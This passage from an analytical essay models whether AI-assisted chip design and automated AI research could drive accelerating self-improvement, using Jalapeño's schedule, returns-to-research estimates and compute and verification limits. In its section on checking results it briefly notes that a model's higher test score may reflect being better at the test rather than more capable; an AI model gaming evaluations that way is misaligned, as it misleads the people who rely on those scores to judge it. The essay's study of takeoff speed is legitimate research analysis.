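| Jalapeño | Smaller circuits, kernels | Working samples, with deployment due to begin by the end of 2026 |
| AMD flagship GPU | Rewritten blocks | Some changes sent for manufacture |
| AMD next flagship CPU | Rewritten blocks | Gains checked by AMD before manufacture |
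| Redwood | Chip design | Running on reprogrammable hardware |
| Frostbite | Whole architecture | Tests before manufacture only |

### A generation with half the design time

Jalapeño's dates show that a shorter design phase removes only part of the wait for a new chip. The first chips for testing came about six months after tape-out in November 2025, and deployment is due to start about 13 months after tape-out. Production will increase during 2027, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output near the end of that year, about 25 months after tape-out. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also stresses how much work remains after even a record-fast tape-out, including testing and raising the share of good chips.

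Suppose a company normally spends 18 months on design and then follows Jalapeño's schedule.

| Design time | Months to first deployment | Months to bulk output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 31 | 43 |
| 9 months | 22 | 34 |
| 4.5 months | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| None | 13 | 25 |

Halving the design time gets the first chips into use 1.41 times as fast and the bulk of them 1.26 times as fast. Halving it again speeds these up by a further 1.26 and 1.15 times. Even if a company could design a chip instantly, it would wait 13 months to use the first ones.

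AI may shorten some of those 13 months as well. If the first six are manufacturing and the other seven are testing and writing software, halving the seven would cut the 22-month schedule to 18.5 months. Current models appear to be good at getting software to run on a new chip, but printing the wafers faster would probably be harder.

Better chips are a separate gain. Suppose each generation doubles performance per watt, and AI adds a further 14% across the whole chip, which is generous. If each generation waits for the previous one to be deployed, performance grows at these rates:

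| | Ordinary chips | Chips 14% better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18-month design | 31% a year | 38% a year |
| 9-month design | 46% a year | 57% a year |

The shorter schedule matters about twice as much as the better chip. The 14% gain happens only once unless AI finds another 14% in every generation.

Both gains raise the growth rate but don't make it keep rising. If every generation has a nine-month design phase, growth stays at 46% a year. Growth accelerates only if each new chip shortens the next chip's schedule or makes the next improvement larger. Even with instant design, a doubling every 13 months would be growth of 90% a year. Faster growth would require larger improvements per generation or faster factories.

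### Has the loop closed?

Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip paper and founded Ricursive Intelligence, are betting that much faster chip design will start a loop of self-improvement. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* that AI methods change faster than anyone can build chips for them. With faster design, they argue, engineers could develop models and chips together, each suited to the other.

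This has some merit, because a chip made for the wrong kind of model wastes much of its power. On the schedule above, if design took nine months instead of 18, engineers would have to guess what models will need in 22 months instead of 31. Even if design were instant, they would still have to guess 13 months ahead. OpenAI made Jalapeño flexible enough to run many kinds of model, so it didn't have to guess as precisely.

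OpenAI describes a wider loop, a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models and products, whose revenue pays for the next infrastructure. So far this loop has relied mostly on other companies' chips. Shan and colleagues note that the models that helped design Jalapeño ran on NVIDIA's GPUs. Jalapeño isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on NVIDIA for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Jalapeño can help with training indirectly by taking over inference and freeing other chips.

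The second generation of Jalapeño was already "deep in development" in August 2026, before OpenAI had deployed the first. Overlapping the generations lets a company release chips more often than the 22-month schedule suggests. It also means the first chip can do little to speed up the design of the second, so the third is the earliest design it could help much with.

That makes the loop strength hard to measure, but the schedule sets a rough limit. Suppose chips become twice as powerful, so that OpenAI can run twice as much AI for the same money. If this halved a nine-month design phase, the next generation would reach its first deployment 1.26 times as fast and bulk output 1.15 times as fast. The speedup would probably be smaller, because some design steps have to happen in order and people still make many of the decisions. When engineers used computers only as tools, a doubling made design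 about 1.1 times as fast. With an 18-month design phase and the same 13 months afterwards, that would make the whole generation 1.06 times as fast.

AI could plausibly make the hardware loop several times stronger, measured by the extra speed per doubling, and chip factories could still determine most of the pace of improvement. Factories don't limit improvements to kernels and training code.

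## Where does the comparison with AI that improves AI hold, and where does it fail?

A chip that AI helped to design still has to be manufactured, while a better method for training AI models can run on existing computers. Some differences like this make AI research more likely to accelerate than the record of compilers and chips suggests, and others make it less likely.

### Keeping the method or changing it

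A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, and it rarely replaces an algorithm. AI developers have much more freedom, because they can adopt a training method that makes a model behave quite differently, as long as the new model does better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that the computing power needed to train or run a language model of a given ability halves about every six months. That is about a fourfold gain each year, compared with 1% to 2% from recent compilers.

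Freedom to change the method doesn't guarantee gains, though. Forethought cites an analysis of many classes of algorithm, which found that close to half had barely improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year.

Training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a better way to do that could in principle speed up AI research directly. The simple method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for it. In November OpenAI proved that no method can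 have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page proof.

For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, n³ is 512 times as large as n^(9/4), but exponents leave out constant factors. If the new method's constant factor were a million times larger, it would match the n³ method only at n = 100 million, and one matrix of that size would take up 10 petabytes at one byte per number. *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* (Weinstein, 2026), written a few months before the result, says it is still hard for methods with lower exponents to beat conventional ones in everyday computing.

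OpenAI's AI also improved on the standard method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n numbers. According to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (December 2026), the new method takes about n times the square root of log n, and OpenAI proved that this is the best possible in the standard model of such calculations. For a billion numbers, log n is about 30 and its square root about 5.5, so the new method would be at most 5.5 times as fast if the two were equally simple.

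Neither result is likely to speed up AI training soon. AlphaEvolve's more modest work on a matrix kernel, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, has probably helped training more. The theorems show that AI can replace a method that people had used or studied for decades, which no compiler does. They also show that such improvements can reach a limit, since nobody can now lower either bound.

### From helping researchers to replacing them

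Chip designers used computers as tools, and doubling the power of those computers probably made design only about 10% faster. Doubling the computing power for an AI that does the research itself would make a bigger difference, because running twice as many copies is like hiring twice as many researchers.

Running a copy of a model also takes far less computing power than training it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers that train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. Each copy may be much less productive than a person. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. But better software would also reduce the thinking time each copy needs.

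The history of chips shows how progress responded when the industry added researchers, so it gives a rough idea of what would happen if AI added them. The Jones equation for research is

growth = θ · L^λ · S^(−β)

Here L is research effort and S is performance. λ is the return on adding effort, and β is the rate at which progress gets harder. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a constant budget, and twice the performance means that the budget runs twice as many of them. Then L = c·S for some constant c, and

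growth = θ · c^λ · S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as S rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. In the chip data, r is about 5.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling of performance takes 15% longer than the last if the number of researchers stays constant. If AI does the research, each doubling of performance also doubles the number of researchers, so the next doubling takes 43% less time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next three take 1.15, 0.66 and 0.38 years, and the whole infinite series takes 4.7 years.

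The record of chip density shows ideas getting harder to find, but it also implies that progress would accelerate under full automation. Each doubling of density made further progress only 13% slower for the same staff, and doubling the staff would easily outweigh that slowdown.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, r is still 5, but each doubling takes only 24% less time than the last, and the whole series takes 8.3 years. A low λ is plausible, because Erdil and colleagues cite a review of economic studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Millions of copies of one model might duplicate work even more than people do, unless they coordinate well.

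Chips are also an unusual case. Bloom and colleagues' figures for corn yields imply an r of only 0.14 to 0.22. If AI research were like crop breeding, each doubling would take far longer than the last, even if AI did all the work.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats research effort as the work of researchers alone, but Bloom and colleagues based their measure of effort on research spending, which also pays for test wafers and equipment. An r of 5 therefore describes what happens when all of these inputs grow together, whereas AI would supply only the thinking.

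One way to allow for this is to write

L = T^w · K^(1−w)

where T is the amount of thinking, K is everything else, and w is the weight of thinking in research. If K stays fixed while T grows with S, growth accelerates only if w·r is above 1. With r at 5, the weight of thinking has to be more than 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, each doubling takes 19% less time than the last. At 0.1, each takes 7% longer.

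Even this may be too generous, because the formula assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of wafers. By Amdahl's law, the physical work would set a minimum time. On the schedule of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, a company that could design chips instantly would still wait 13 months to use the first ones. And β may not stay at 0.2 as transistors approach the size of atoms.

Automating most of the research would not produce the same result as automating all of it. Suppose AI does 90% of the work almost instantly and people do the rest. Research becomes ten times as fast, but better AI then adds almost nothing because the remaining time is spent on human work. Growth jumps once and then slows as ideas get harder to find. It would return to its original rate after about 17 doublings with a β of 0.2, or fewer than three with a β of 1.2.

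If people did only 1% of the work, research could become 100 times as fast, and that single jump might be hard to tell from an explosion while it was happening. But for research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the work people still do.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of intellectual tasks to being able to do all of them. The model includes spending on computers and research on better chips as well as software. Davidson's median estimate was about three years, with an 80% range from under a year to more than twelve.

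### Improving software without a factory

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop that improves only software from loops that improve chip technology or expand chip production. The software loop can run on existing machines. Compilers could also be improved on existing machines, but once a new compiler had compiled itself, people still made the next improvement.

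Forethought illustrates the software loop with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two copies on the same computers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the whole series fits into eight months. In both cases each doubling takes more papers than the last, but progress accelerates if the number grows by a factor of less than two, which means that r is above 1.

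*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates r for real software. It relies most on Stockfish, a chess program whose developers publish their code and test each change. Epoch AI worked out how much extra computing time would have improved play as much as the changes to the code did, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

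For each of four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing on it. The table shows its central estimates, as Forethought reports them, alongside those for chips and the US economy. The last column assumes that AI does all the research, that λ is 1 and that no other input matters.

| Field | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
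| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 5 | 0.57 |
| Programs for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| US economy | 0.32 | 4.4 |

None of the software estimates differs from 1 by a statistically significant amount. For image recognition, the range is 0.8 to 2.4.

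They also measure somewhat different things. The image recognition figure describes how efficiently people can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers that a budget can support depends on how efficiently a model runs. Unlike the others, the chess figure counts tests instead of people, so it shows the return to running more experiments, which AI researchers could not do freely without more computers. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, and a smooth growth equation doesn't capture such jumps.

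Forethought adjusts these estimates upwards because better training methods multiply the gains from better ways of using a trained model, and because new abilities can be worth more than efficiency. It estimates an r of about 1 to 4 for AI software, then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where computing power stays fixed.

Progress could be fast even if r is at the lower end. If full automation cuts the doubling time for AI software to a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Including the first month's doubling, software improves 32-fold in ten months. With an r of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Eventually r would have to fall, because no software can do unlimited work on a fixed computer. In 2023 Davidson put the chance of an accelerating phase driven by software alone at about 65%, and guessed that such a phase would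 improve software between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models how progress would slow as software approached its limits, which it estimates are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

Better chips would make acceleration easier. Davidson estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware historically and 5 for the GPUs used in AI, though Forethought says both may be somewhat too high. Suppose r is 5 for chips and 0.83 for software. Doubling the total research done on each would then let the same budget run 2^5.83, or about 57, times as many AI researchers. Acceleration requires only that the two values of r add up to more than 1. So even if software progress would slow down by itself, software and chips improving together could accelerate, but factories would limit how soon the new chips arrived.

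### Computing power and time

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Past gains in software came while that power was growing quickly, so some of the gains that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Erdil and colleagues list this as one way a measure of research effort can go wrong.

A made-up but plausible example shows how much this matters. Suppose that in one year researchers get 1.6 times as much done, computing power for experiments grows fourfold, and software becomes 3.5 times as efficient. The table gives r for different values of w, the weight given to thinking. It uses the formula from the chip calculation, with computing power as the other input.

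| Weight of thinking | r when both inputs grow | r when only thinking grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

With a fixed amount of computing power, this loop accelerates only if the weight is above 0.64. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.6 cuts r to a third, partly because less of the past progress is attributed to researchers and partly because adding only researchers would contribute less to future progress. The true weight is uncertain. If thinking can't replace experiments at all beyond some point, the loop slows down whatever the weight, because extra researchers would have nothing to test their ideas on.

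*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that arguments on this subject rest on weak data and misspecified models. It finds suggestive but highly uncertain evidence that returns are high enough for acceleration, and calls for targeted experiments. Yudkowsky's test with the bonds suggests one such experiment, in which a company could give some research teams more computing power and others more AI assistants, then compare how much each group's progress speeds up. A commenter on the article preferred to study the barriers to automating real research tasks, such as how much data an AI needs to learn them.

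Forethought gives several reasons why a shortage of computing power may not stop the loop. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or work on methods that need little training. Yudkowsky argues more generally that an intelligent system will look for a way around an obstacle, unlike a pile of uranium, which does nothing about a rod that absorbs its neutrons.

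These replies work best if small experiments are enough to make important discoveries. If those discoveries appear only in models as large as the best ones, developers will use each gain in efficiency to make the next model larger, and their experiments will need as much computing power as before. Epoch AI thinks better software might not substantially reduce the computing power that experiments need, and it doesn't think the data provide strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

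Recent evidence from inside Anthropic supports both sides. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders typically overestimated the number. So large advances don't always need much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which includes many experiments besides the final training run.

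Experiments and training also take time. Training a leading model can take months, which resembles the wait for a chip factory. But AI developers can choose to train faster, while a chip company has no equivalent choice because a wafer has to go through hundreds of manufacturing steps. In Forethought's example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, developers can make a run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the last, the total never exceeds six months, however many runs there are. If every run takes at least two weeks, at most 26 can be done in a row each year. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion more than prevent one.

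### Checking the results

People can easily check a self-compiled compiler by comparing two files, although that test misses some errors. Checking a chip is much harder and takes about half of a project's time. AI research includes some work that is as easy to check as a compiler and some that is as hard to check as a chip.

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean, and OpenAI released its matrix result with a partial proof of this kind. A kernel is also fairly easy to test, since a program can time it and compare its output with the old kernel's. AI can therefore try many versions of a kernel without waiting for people. But to find out whether a new training method is better, someone has to train a model with it and decide what to measure. A higher test score may mean that the model is more capable, or only that it is better at the test.

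Chip designers have a similar problem, because equivalence checking can't show that the RTL code describes what people wanted. If checking takes half of a research project's time and doesn't speed up, doing everything else instantly would only make the project twice as fast. AI can do some of the checking too, but then people need a reason to trust the checker. Wheeler's method tests a compiler with an unrelated one. People could similarly use independently developed models to check AI's work, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

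In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They think the speed at which AI's effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities.

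If that chasm persists, the number of effective AI researchers won't grow in proportion to performance, which the calculation with r requires. AI might do nearly all the work on proofs and kernels while people still chose which larger projects to pursue and judged the results. Research could then become ten times as fast, as in the example with 90% automation, without continuing to accelerate. Kapoor and colleagues' view would be harder to defend if AI became reliable at judging open-ended research, because people would then have less work left to do.
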